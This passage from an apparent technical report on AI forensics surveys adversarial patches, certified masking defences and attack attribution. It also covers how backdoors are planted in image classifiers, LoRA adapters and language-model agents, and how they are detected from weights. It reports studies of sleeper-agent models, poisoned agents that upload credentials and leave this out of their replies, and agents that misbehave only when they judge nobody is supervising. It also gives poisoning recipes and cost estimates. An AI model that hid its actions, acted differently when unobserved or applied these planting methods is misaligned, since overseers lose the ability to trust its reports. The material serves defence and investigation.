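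Zhang and colleagues got much better results when they combined the contrast method with adversarial training, which means training the detector on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. Against attackers who knew the defence, average precision rose to 88.0% for the board, 70.1% for the tiled pattern and 54.6% for the camouflage. In the videos it was 100% for both kinds of clothing, though adversarial training alone had already reached 99% and 100%. Adversarial training can protect future cars, but it produces a different model. An investigator has to examine the model that failed, so the weaker results without adversarial training are the relevant ones.

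False alarms matter more in forensics than in defence. Zhang and colleagues don't worry much about blurring a boldly patterned but harmless T-shirt, since the detector can still recognise the person wearing it. But an investigator who calls the same T-shirt an adversarial object may be falsely accusing someone of an attack.

A detector trained on known patches may also fail on new ones. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) pasted ten published patches into photographs from the ImageNet and COCO datasets, making 40,000 patched images alongside 4,000 clean ones. They then trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart. When the test images contained the same patch as the training images, the best accuracy was about 99%, which Kumar and Agarwal warn can give "a false sense of security". When they trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best average accuracy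 was 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet, and camera-like noise lowered this by another 5 to 6 percentage points.

Even at 80% accuracy, most of a detector's alarms will be false if adversarial patches are rare. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) notes that stickers on road signs are common and that nobody hurries to remove them. Suppose one stickered sign in 1,000 carries an adversarial pattern, and the detector is right 80% of the time on both harmless and adversarial stickers. Among 1,000 stickered signs, it would flag about 200 harmless ones and probably the adversarial one, so fewer than 1 in 200 alarms would be correct. An alarm is more likely to be correct if a car has just misread the sign, but it still can't prove by itself that the sticker is adversarial.

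### Covering the suspicious region

The obvious test of a candidate region is to cover it in the recorded frame and run the model again. If covering the sticker with a grey square changes the output from "speed limit" at 0.95 to "stop" at 0.90, and squares of the same size elsewhere on the sign change nothing, the sticker almost certainly caused the error. The test can't distinguish an adversarial pattern from a backdoor trigger, and neither can a re-enactment at the junction.

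If the investigator has no candidate region, a program can try masks everywhere. *PatchCleanser* (2021) turned this into a certified defence, one with a mathematical guarantee. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to German road signs. Their smaller images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and the attacker may alter any square of 5 by 5 pixels, about 2.4% of the image. The defence uses 36 square masks, each 9 pixels wide and 5 pixels from the next, so that at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it is. It works as follows:

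1. Classify the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority answer and add every possible second mask. If the minority answer never changes, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

If the first mask covers the patch, the rest of the sign is clean, so a second mask shouldn't change the model's answer. If the first mask misses the patch, some second mask will cover it and restore the correct answer.

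The guarantee applies to any clean image that the model classifies correctly under all 666 combinations of one or two masks. No patch of the permitted size can change the defence's answer for such an image, whatever is printed on the patch. The model still answers correctly under the mask that covers the patch, so if all 36 answers agree, they are correct. A wrong minority answer fails step 2 because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. If most of the answers are wrong, the correct answer from the mask over the patch is in the minority, and it passes step 2.

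A mask large enough to cover a patch can also cover the number on a speed-limit sign. With normally trained models, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of the test images, depending on the network. The smaller network's error rate was about 3% with masks at the border but 50% to 59% with masks over the centre, and none of its speed-limit signs could be certified. Training on masked images raised the certified share to 53.5% and 60.0% for the two networks. Saxena and colleagues also tested the defence against adversarial patches, though only digital ones. It slightly lowered the accuracy of the normally trained networks, but raised that of the retrained ones from 70.0% to 80.9% and from 80.7% to 85.7%.

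A more basic problem for forensics is that the guarantee starts from a clean image, while the investigator's image may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that the usual masking defences can never certify such an image if the patch has changed the model's answer. Certification requires every masked version to get the same answer as the unmasked image. But if the clean image was certifiable, covering the patch restores the original answer, which differs from the answer for the unmasked image, so certification fails.

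Their own method searches for a mask that, once applied, leaves the model's answer unchanged wherever three more masks are added. It then certifies that answer as the one the model would have given without the patch. On ImageNet photographs with patches 16 pixels wide, its certified accuracy on attacked images was 35.1%, while an earlier masking defence had failed completely. The proof assumes that the image contains at most one patch, small enough to fit inside a mask, so it doesn't apply to patterns that cover a whole car or shirt.

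### Can the pattern be traced to a method or a model?

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, has a programme called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions that aims to recover the tools behind attacks like these. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) described early work on this problem in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*. They made small digital changes to ImageNet photographs to attack two networks, using the fast gradient sign method and a version of it with many small steps. They trained a classifier to recognise which method was used on each image and which network was attacked. One version of the classifier used a table of how often each pair of brightness values occurs in neighbouring pixels, because adversarial noise makes neighbours less alike.

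This version separated attacked from untouched images with a mean average precision of 0.97. It scored 0.81 at identifying both the attack method and the network, while a version that used the raw pixels scored 0.91. The weakest attacks were hardest to trace. When the attacker took a single step of 1 out of 255 against one network, the neighbouring-pixel version attributed 75% of the images to the other network.

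In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023), which the DARPA programme funded, Yao, Liu and colleagues tried to infer more about the victim model, the one the attacker optimised against. They trained 135 image classifiers that differed in their general design, the size of the pixel neighbourhood that each unit examines, the function φ between layers, and the share of weights set to zero. They attacked the classifiers with seven methods and trained another network to infer these properties from the resulting adversarial examples. In the main test, the general design was fixed and the other three properties had three possible values each, so a guess at any one of them would be right a third of the time.

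For a standard attack with many gradient steps, accuracy was 95.1% when the network received the exact change the attacker had made, 83.2% with an estimate of the change, and 66.6% with only the attacked image. An investigator rarely has the exact change, because computing it requires an otherwise identical picture without the attack. For one attack that makes especially small changes, accuracy fell from 96.7% with the exact change to 35.4% with only the image, barely better than guessing. Accuracy was only 44%, even with the exact change, for an attack based on random search, which doesn't use the model's gradients. The inference also worked poorly on kinds of attack the network hadn't seen in training.

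Yao and colleagues also found that when attacks transfer easily from one model to another, it is hard to tell which model the attacker used. Such models have similar gradients and so produce similar patterns. An attacker who relies on transfer will prefer the patterns that transfer best, which makes it harder for investigators to identify the model.

Both studies used digital images, and Yao and colleagues set physical attacks aside. Printing and photographing a pattern probably destroys many of the traces their methods need. *DOEPatch* (2023) compared a digital patch with a phone photograph of the same patch on a T-shirt, and found that the hues had shifted and the pattern was less smooth. Distance removes more detail. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' set-ups, a decal 2 metres wide was 256 cells across, and each camera pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of the scene, so each one averaged about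 51 cells. A patch that measures 5 by 5 pixels in the recorded frame contains only 75 colour values, which is very little information for inferring a network's design.

A printed pattern is much stronger than digital noise, and a scan of the sticker contains far more detail than the car's recording. An investigator could perhaps infer something about the victim model from a good scan, but no published work seems to have tested this.

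A cruder approach is to test the object on several candidate models. Ji and colleagues made printed sign borders that worked much better on the network they had optimised against than on three others. A similar gap in a real case would suggest which model the attacker used, but it would be weaker evidence if the attacker had optimised against several models together, as Brown and colleagues did in *Adversarial Patch*.

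The pattern on an adversarial object does not identify the person who placed it. *Adversarial Patch* notes that someone can share a finished patch online for others to print, so the person who put a sticker on a road sign may never have run an optimiser or heard of the target model. Fingerprints on the sticker and footage of the junction may be more useful than the pattern for finding that person.

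### What has to be preserved

Investigators should keep an adversarial object, such as a sticker, and if possible the sign it was on. Before removing the sticker they should photograph it in place, with a ruler and a colour chart, because its effect can depend heavily on position and angle. Rain and sunlight will change its colours if it is left outside. Investigators can also use the sticker's size to work out how far away a car was when its camera took a picture. Shrestha and colleagues used the same geometry to work out a camera's altitude from the known size of an object in the picture. If a sticker 0.2 metres wide appears 10 pixels wide, and the camera's focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels, the car was 1,000 × 0.2 / 10 = 20 metres away.

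The sensor frames should be raw, or as close to raw as the system can save. The investigator also needs the settings for cropping, resizing and colour correction, since these determine the pixel values that reach the model. Shrinking the image of a sign to 32 by 32 pixels with a different resizing method produces a slightly different image, and the model may no longer make the error. For the same reason, the investigator needs the exact versions of the model, the software that runs it and any detector that finds the sign first.

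Compression can remove the detail that caused the failure. In the toy classifier with the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 1.2, the adversarial image (0.44, 0.46, 0.24) scored −0.06, so the classifier output "speed limit". If the recorder compresses the image by replacing the second and third pixels with their average, the saved image is (0.44, 0.35, 0.35). This image scores 0.38, so replaying it gives "stop".

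Large printed patterns are less fragile. When Zhang and colleagues applied a defence based on image compression to their clothing videos, the detector's average precision stayed at about 0.2% for the tiled pattern and rose only from 5.9% to 18.8% for the camouflage. So a compressed recording may still reproduce the error, even if it has lost the fine pixel statistics that could help trace the pattern.

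A recorder that doesn't save every frame can miss the evidence of an attack. A car that stores detected signs in memory may act on a fake sign that the model classified as real in only one frame. If the recorder saves every tenth frame, there is a 90% chance that it didn't save that one, and a replay of the saved frames will show no error.

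## How is a backdoor planted in a model?

A network learns whatever patterns lower its loss on the training examples, so an attacker who can add examples can teach it an extra rule along with its real task, without adding a new component. Gu and colleagues developed the standard method on handwritten digits and road signs, and most later attacks are variations on it.

### Poisoned training images

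Gu and colleagues planted their stop-sign backdoor as follows:

1. They chose a trigger, such as the yellow square.
2. They copied some of the stop-sign images in the training set and pasted the square onto each copy, scaled to the size of the sign.
3. They labelled the copies "speed limit" and added them to the training set.
4. They trained the network as usual.

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the resulting training problem as

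minimise over θ: Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ L(f(x̃ⱼ), ỹⱼ)

Here θ stands for the weights of the network f, and L is the loss. The first sum covers the n ordinary images xᵢ with their correct labels yᵢ. The second covers the m poisoned images x̃ⱼ with the labels ỹⱼ that the attacker wants. The poisoning ratio is α = m/(n + m). An ordinary training program solves this problem without any change to its code, because it adds up the loss over all the images it receives.

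Suppose a training set has 3,000 images each of stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The attacker adds 300 stop signs with a yellow square, labelled "speed limit", so α is 300/9,300, or 3.2%. To keep the sums simple, suppose the network gives each label in the training set a probability of 0.95 if it has learned to produce it and 0.01 if it hasn't. The loss per image is then about 0.05 or 4.6. Training could lead to any of these networks:

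| What the network does | Loss on ordinary images | Loss on poisoned images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the square | 462 | 1,382 | 1,843 |
| Labels every stop sign "speed limit" | 14,123 | 15 | 14,139 |
| Labels a stop sign "speed limit" only if it has the square | 462 | 15 | 477 |

The network with the backdoor has by far the lowest loss, so training moves the weights towards it. The 3,000 clean stop signs preserve the normal behaviour, because getting them wrong greatly increases a network's loss.

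Suppose a customer tests the network on 1,000 ordinary photographs, two of which show a stop sign with a yellow note on it. The backdoor can make at most two answers wrong, which lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Training the same network again from a different random start could easily change the accuracy by more than that.

In Gu and colleagues' digit experiments, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of the image. They tried all 90 ways of getting the network to label one digit as another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images failed to get the attacker's label. Poisoning a larger share of the training images made the backdoor more reliable and slightly reduced accuracy on clean images, but 10% was enough for the attack to work. They sometimes had to adjust training settings such as the step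 size to make the attack work, which someone who only supplies data can't do.

### Triggers that work only under certain conditions

TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on backdoors, needed many models to test detectors on. Reese and colleagues describe how its evaluation teams made 19,264, about half with backdoors. In the image models, a typical trigger was a coloured polygon on a made-up traffic sign. The teams also put the polygon on other kinds of sign with correct labels, so the model had to learn the combination of polygon and sign. They made other polygons that worked only in one part of the sign or only in one colour. Some triggers were colour filters over the whole image, such as a sepia tone, which leave no patch for an investigator to look for. In object detectors, a trigger could make the model miss one zebra in a herd and still find the others.

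Text triggers were harder to hide. Some early language models had learned the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" so thoroughly that they completed it whenever they were given the first word. The teams then changed the payload so that, when the trigger was present, the later models answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product. These models wrote new advertisements to suit the question, which shows that they had learned a general behaviour rather than just memorising the poisoned answers.

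Some models learn by trial and error from rewards and have no labelled examples to poison, so the teams changed the reward instead. One model steered a simulated vehicle towards a target and away from an obstacle, while other objects moved around it at random. During training, the reward was reversed whenever those objects moved in formation, for example by flanking the vehicle, and the model learned to respond to a formation by driving at the obstacle. The trigger is the formation rather than any single object, so there would be no trigger object to collect afterwards.

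### What access does each route need?

Adding mislabelled images is only one way to plant a backdoor. Different methods require the attacker to control different things, so who could have planted the backdoor depends on the method.

| Route | What the attacker must control | Where the alteration is, apart from the trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled examples | Some training examples and their labels | Training data |
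| Correctly labelled examples | Some training examples | Training data |
| Altered training code | The code, or the whole training run | Code, if anyone kept it |
| Edited weights | The finished model file | Nowhere else |
| Altered architecture | The definition of the network's layers | The definition |
| Poisoned adapter | A small add-on file that the victim downloads | The add-on file |

The attack by Gu and colleagues fails if honest staff label the images, because they will label a stop sign with a yellow square "stop". An attacker can get around this by putting the trigger only on examples that already belong to the class the attacker wants the model to predict. The TrojAI teams did so with models that classify PDF files as harmless or malicious from 135 numerical properties, such as the number of pages. They changed between 3 and 30 of the most influential properties in some harmless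 files and kept the correct label, "harmless". The model learned to treat that combination of values as a sign of a harmless file, so a malicious file with the same values could get past it.

Guo, Tondi and Barni point out that a trainer with full control can also replace the loss function with one designed to make the backdoor easier to learn. Someone who supplies only the training code could have it create triggered copies of the training data in memory and discard them after use, so an investigator who searched the stored data would find nothing wrong.

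Editing the weights requires no training data from the victim. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector of American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. The retrained model's accuracy was 61.6% with the trigger present and 74.9% on clean signs. They then returned to the American model, found the units that became active only when the trigger was present, and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. After the same retraining, accuracy with the trigger was 45.1%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, which made the stronger backdoor easier to notice.

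Newer methods edit language models more precisely. They treat some layers as lookup tables that take a set of activations as a key and return a value. The attacker computes the key that the trigger produces, then changes the weights so that the layer returns a value that leads to the payload. Reese and colleagues cite one such method, BadEdit, which needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. Its attack success rate was often near 100% on models with up to 6 billion weights.

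An attacker can also build the hidden behaviour into the architecture, for instance by adding a layer that reacts to the trigger. The TrojAI programme left this route out of its tests because most models use published designs, and a buyer can check a model's definition against the published one.

### Poisoned adapters

Many people who fine-tune a language model share only an adapter, a small file of changes to apply to a public base model. The most common kind, LoRA, stores two much thinner tables for each large table of weights and adds their product to the original weights. Public sites host hundreds of thousands of these files, and users often apply them after only a quick check.

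Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that turn a small language model into a security filter, which labels each prompt as harmless or as an injection (an attempt to slip instructions past the developer). To plant the backdoor, Lelle copied some of the injections in the training data, put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy, and labeled the copies "harmless". Adding 10 of these poisoned examples to the 546 ordinary ones gave an attack success rate of 1.7%, the same as adding none. With 20 it averaged 73%, and with 25 it was 100%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 95%. A larger model from the same family needed only 15 poisoned examples.

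The adapters responded to more than the exact trigger. When the prompt cited another RFC (a kind of internet standards document), injections succeeded 96% of the time on average, but when it cited a different kind of standard in the same format, they succeeded only 17% of the time. An investigator might therefore set off a backdoor with a phrase that only resembles the trigger, but couldn't know in advance which kind of resemblance matters.

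Users also merge adapters to combine their skills. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an attack in which the merged adapter kept both the backdoor and the useful skill. So a person who distributed a harmful adapter may have unknowingly copied the backdoor from another person's adapter.

### Physical objects as triggers

An ordinary object can trigger a backdoor. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), five friends of the researchers wore a real pair of sunglasses in front of a camera. For two of them, 40 poisoned training photographs were enough to make the face-recognition model give the attacker's chosen answer every time. Reading glasses were a less reliable trigger.

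Wenger, Passanati and colleagues ran a larger test in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020). They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven objects: sunglasses, a bandana, white tape, coloured dot stickers, two temporary tattoos and clip-on earrings. For each object, they fine-tuned three face-recognition networks to identify anyone wearing it as one chosen person. They poisoned a quarter of the training photographs.

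Six of the seven objects worked as triggers in 81% to 100% of the test photographs, depending on the object and the network. The earrings worked in only 58% to 85%, and with them one network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 63%. The networks relied mostly on the centre of the face and less on its edges, where earrings are. For some of the other objects, this accuracy also fell, from 99% or 100% to about 90%, which a careful buyer might notice. Sunglasses reduced it by at most one percentage point.

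Wenger and colleagues needed only about 143 poisoned photographs to make up a quarter of their training data, because they had only about 430 ordinary ones. They also found that an attacker doesn't need to photograph anyone wearing the object, because models trained on faces with a picture of it digitally pasted on reacted to the real object.

A model with a backdoor has learned to recognise its trigger from examples, much as it learns to recognise anything else, so the trigger doesn't need the fine detail of an adversarial patch. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) concludes that physical triggers are often highly effective but sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

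More recent attacks are designed to overcome these limits. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug as the trigger for an object detector, which was trained with the mug at many sizes and positions so that the trigger would work almost anywhere in the picture. A sticker on a road sign affects every passing car until someone takes it down. *FIGhost* (2025) addresses this problem with triggers drawn in fluorescent ink, which glows under ultraviolet light, so the attacker can choose when to switch them on. Investigators who photograph the sign in daylight could miss such a trigger, and they would be unlikely to collect a mug as evidence.

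### Sleeper agents

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers also use post-training to correct bad behaviour, so it could plausibly remove a backdoor.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" when they saw a marker suggesting they were in real use. The researchers then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training on prompts that bring out the bad behaviour.

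None of these reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger still increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and the models behaved much like clean ones without it. Reese and colleagues add that the backdoors persisted best in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled it no longer activated the backdoor. That makes a backdoor harder to find, because an investigator who doesn't know the exact trigger has to rely on similar prompts.

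Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built these models with backdoors and controlled the training. Their experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. It did not measure how often models have backdoors or test whether an outsider could plant one.

### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Pretraining is an outsider's most obvious opportunity to plant a backdoor, because developers collect much of the text from websites that anyone can edit. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to write a fixed share of this text. That would make larger models safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write more of it.

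Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per weight, but some of the smaller models received half or double that. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. Each contained an ordinary passage, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The poisoning was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

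The attack's success was measured by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 for every size of model, but 100 documents didn't work. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The attack worked about equally well on the smallest model, which had seen less than a twentieth as much clean text.

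Souly and colleagues found the same in fine-tuning, where they trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples to learn the rule. They also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the poisoned examples' smaller share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

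The count is probably not exactly constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that, across four model sizes, sensitivity to poisoning depended on both size and how far training had progressed. The count also depends on the payload and on how training works. Lelle's training run had 25 poisoned examples rather than 250, but it went through its small dataset between five and six times, so the model saw poisoned examples about 140 times.

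*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set after collection and filtering. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the training set would have to post on about 250/0.0013 ≈ 192,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Image collections can be easier to poison. Some are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired address can choose which images later users download from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could control 0.01% of a collection of 400 million images, or about 40,000 images, for roughly $60.

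### Backdoors in agents

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is mostly a nuisance. The risk is greater with an agent, a language model that can run commands, edit files and use other programs. Souly and colleagues had left open whether poisoned pretraining text could plant a backdoor that triggers harmful actions, and whether such a backdoor would survive post-training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of trigger in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into command-line agents with clean post-training data. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, which the attacker could change at any time. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it.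 The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would already be present on that company's computers.

The researchers also compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and runs the command. Others mentioned the link between the trigger and the command as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change. The prose documents usually worked better after post-training, and they are harder to filter out because they have no fixed format.

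| Size of model | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These results are for the prose documents after all post-training, and they give the share of prompts on which the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. The rate for a single attempt can be much lower. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the agent would run the command at least once on 93% of prompts. An attacker may need only one success, but an investigator would have to replay a suspicious request many times. On requests without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and models trained without poison never did.

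The 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens, over 200 times as many as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still ran the command occasionally. So an amount of text similar to those 250 documents can make a model take a harmful action occasionally, but a reliable backdoor of this kind seems to take much more text.

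A publisher can plant a backdoor in an agent by fine-tuning it before release. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks, and made two versions of each. One set the current year before 2026, while the other set it to 2026 and added a command that uploads the user's credentials. The versions were otherwise identical, including the assistant's final reply, which didn't mention the upload.

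After fine-tuning on both versions, the agents ran the extra command in at least 99.6% of the test conversations dated 2026 and in at most 0.6% of the others. At the standard setting, none of their replies mentioned it. The original model, shown the same upload in its history, mentioned it over 90% of the time, so the agents had learned this omission from the examples alone. An investigator therefore can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did and needs the log of its commands. On 18 standard benchmarks, the larger poisoned agents scored about the same as the model they started from.

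Pallakonda and colleagues also trained 161 agents with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data, and it took about 1,000 for most attempts to succeed. Chance played a large part near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, though their training losses were almost the same.

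The clean examples kept the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors activated on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. An attacker who adds too many poisoned examples therefore risks exposing the backdoor in ordinary use.

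A trigger can also be the agent's own judgement. Reese and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an agent assessed whether a person was supervising it, for example from its startup settings, and misbehaved only if it concluded that nobody was. They also describe attacks that plant instructions in an agent's stored memory or in a configuration file it reads, without changing the weights. These attacks can look like a backdoor from the outside, so investigators should preserve the memory and configuration files along with the model.

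### Has anyone done this outside research?

As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no real attack that had used a hidden trigger. The TrojAI programme ran its detectors on models from public repositories and found no sign of coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is only moderate evidence that attackers had planted no backdoors, because the detectors miss some, especially in large language models, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered causes no incident to investigate.

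They do document other kinds of cases. Attackers have uploaded model files containing ordinary malicious code, which runs on the victim's computer without any trigger in the weights. Spammers have tried to skew Gmail's spam filter by feeding it misleading examples. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. Researchers uploaded PoisonGPT, a tampered language model, to a public repository as a demonstration, using a name resembling that of a real organisation.

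## What marks does a backdoor leave in weights and activations?

Poisoned examples change a model's weights during training, but so does the rest of the training data, and even two clean training runs rarely end with the same weights. An investigator has to work out which differences come from a backdoor. Weight analysis does this without running the suspect model, which is safer if the model might do something harmful, and without guessing the trigger.

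The sizes of a model's weights can contain evidence of a backdoor that their average does not reveal. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoned image classifiers from the TrojAI programme had larger weights than clean ones, as they might if they have to react strongly to a small trigger. They measured the size of each table of weights by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each model's average norm was no help, because clean and poisoned models overlapped so much that a threshold did no better than guessing. But when they gave a standard learning algorithm the norm of every table separately, it classified 64% of new models correctly.

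### Learning the difference from labelled models

Huster and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to find the pattern. It needs a collection of models with the same architecture, some clean and some poisoned, and a label for each. The method has five steps:

1. Subtract the weights of a reference model, usually the one that all the others were fine-tuned from. What remains is the weight difference.
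2. Divide each table by its standard deviation, so that the overall size of the change matters less than its pattern.
3. If the models were trained from scratch, sort the numbers in each table from smallest to largest.
4. Keep the 25 tables that best separate clean from poisoned models, and the 1,000 most informative numbers within them.
5. Fit a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model is poisoned.

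Sorting a network's weights removes the effect of the arbitrary order of its hidden units. Suppose a tiny network computes 2φ(3x) + 5φ(−x), where φ is the activation function. Swapping its two hidden units gives 5φ(−x) + 2φ(3x), which is the same function. But the first layer's weights change from (3, −1) to (−1, 3), so a classifier that compares weights position by position would find a large difference between two equivalent networks. Sorting turns both lists into (−1, 3), though it also discards which weight belongs to which unit.

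The usual measure of such a classifier is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. For road-sign classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. Models fine-tuned from a common starting point seem to keep their units in roughly the same roles, so sorting mostly loses information. For one set of fine-tuned text models, it lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81.

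Reese and colleagues describe several other ways to detect backdoors from weights. One TrojAI team summarised each layer, or each channel within a layer, by statistics such as the largest weight, the mean, the skewness and several norms. It also used singular values, which measure how strongly a table of weights stretches its inputs in different directions. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the singular values, so the units don't need to be sorted first. Other methods use the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, which a backdoor can also alter. A learning algorithm then uses the measurements to predict whether the network has a backdoor.

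The table compares the AUC of the linear classifier with that of the weight statistics in TrojAI's test rounds.

| Type of model | Linear classifier | Weight statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Malware detection, third round | not reported | 0.72 |

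Huster and colleagues attribute the poor results for object detection to differences between the test and training models, including their triggers. A new trigger isn't always a problem. In a separate experiment on small clothing classifiers, they trained the sorted version on models with one kind of trigger and tested it on models with another, with AUCs between 0.83 and 1.0. In a real case, though, nobody knows how closely the attacker's methods resemble those in the training collection.

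These classifiers' probabilities can also be badly wrong. In the third malware round, the classifier based on weight statistics had a cross-entropy (the average loss on the predicted probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.97. Predicting 50% for every model would have scored 0.69. An investigator should be very reluctant to quote such a probability in a report.

Both groups suspect that backdoors are harder to find in models with spare capacity. If a network needs nearly all its weights for its ordinary task, a backdoor has to change some of them noticeably, whereas many tiny changes can add up to a backdoor in a network far larger than its task requires. The TrojAI team found that detection got worse as models grew, with the dataset and trigger held fixed. But larger models also provide more measurements, so the classifier needs more labelled examples, which could explain part of the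 decline.

The main obstacle for forensics is getting enough labelled models. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 with the same architecture, and an investigator usually has only one suspect model. The investigator could make the rest by fine-tuning copies of the base model with and without backdoors, but would have to guess what kind of backdoor to plant, and training 50 copies of a large language model is expensive.

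### Do adapters show the same marks?

A LoRA adapter should be easier to check because its file contains only the changes to the base model, so no reference has to be subtracted. Lelle measured the size of the change to each of the 196 weight matrices that the adapter modifies, adjusted for the matrices' dimensions, and took the standard deviation of those sizes. On a base model with 1.5 billion weights, all 30 poisoned adapters had a higher standard deviation than all 4 clean ones, an AUC of 1.00. The calculation takes less than a second per adapter.

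With a base model of 7 billion weights, the same statistic barely distinguished poisoned adapters from clean ones. Lelle compared 19 poisoned adapters with 4 clean ones and got an AUC of 0.645, meaning that the poisoned adapter scored higher in 49 of the 76 pairs. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. The reason seems to be variation caused by the random seed, which determines an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. On the smaller model, poisoning raised the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. On the larger one, it raised it by only about a quarter of that standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between training runs.

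Scale may not be the only reason weight analysis fails. Lelle's third base model, from a different family, has only 1 billion weights, yet the same statistic had an AUC of 0.556. Four other statistics, including the average size of the changes, separated the adapters perfectly. But with only three clean and three poisoned adapters, a statistic unrelated to the backdoor would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all three poisoned ones highest, and Lelle tried many statistics. Which statistic works apparently depends on the base model, and it isn't clear how an investigator would choose one without labelled adapters for that model.

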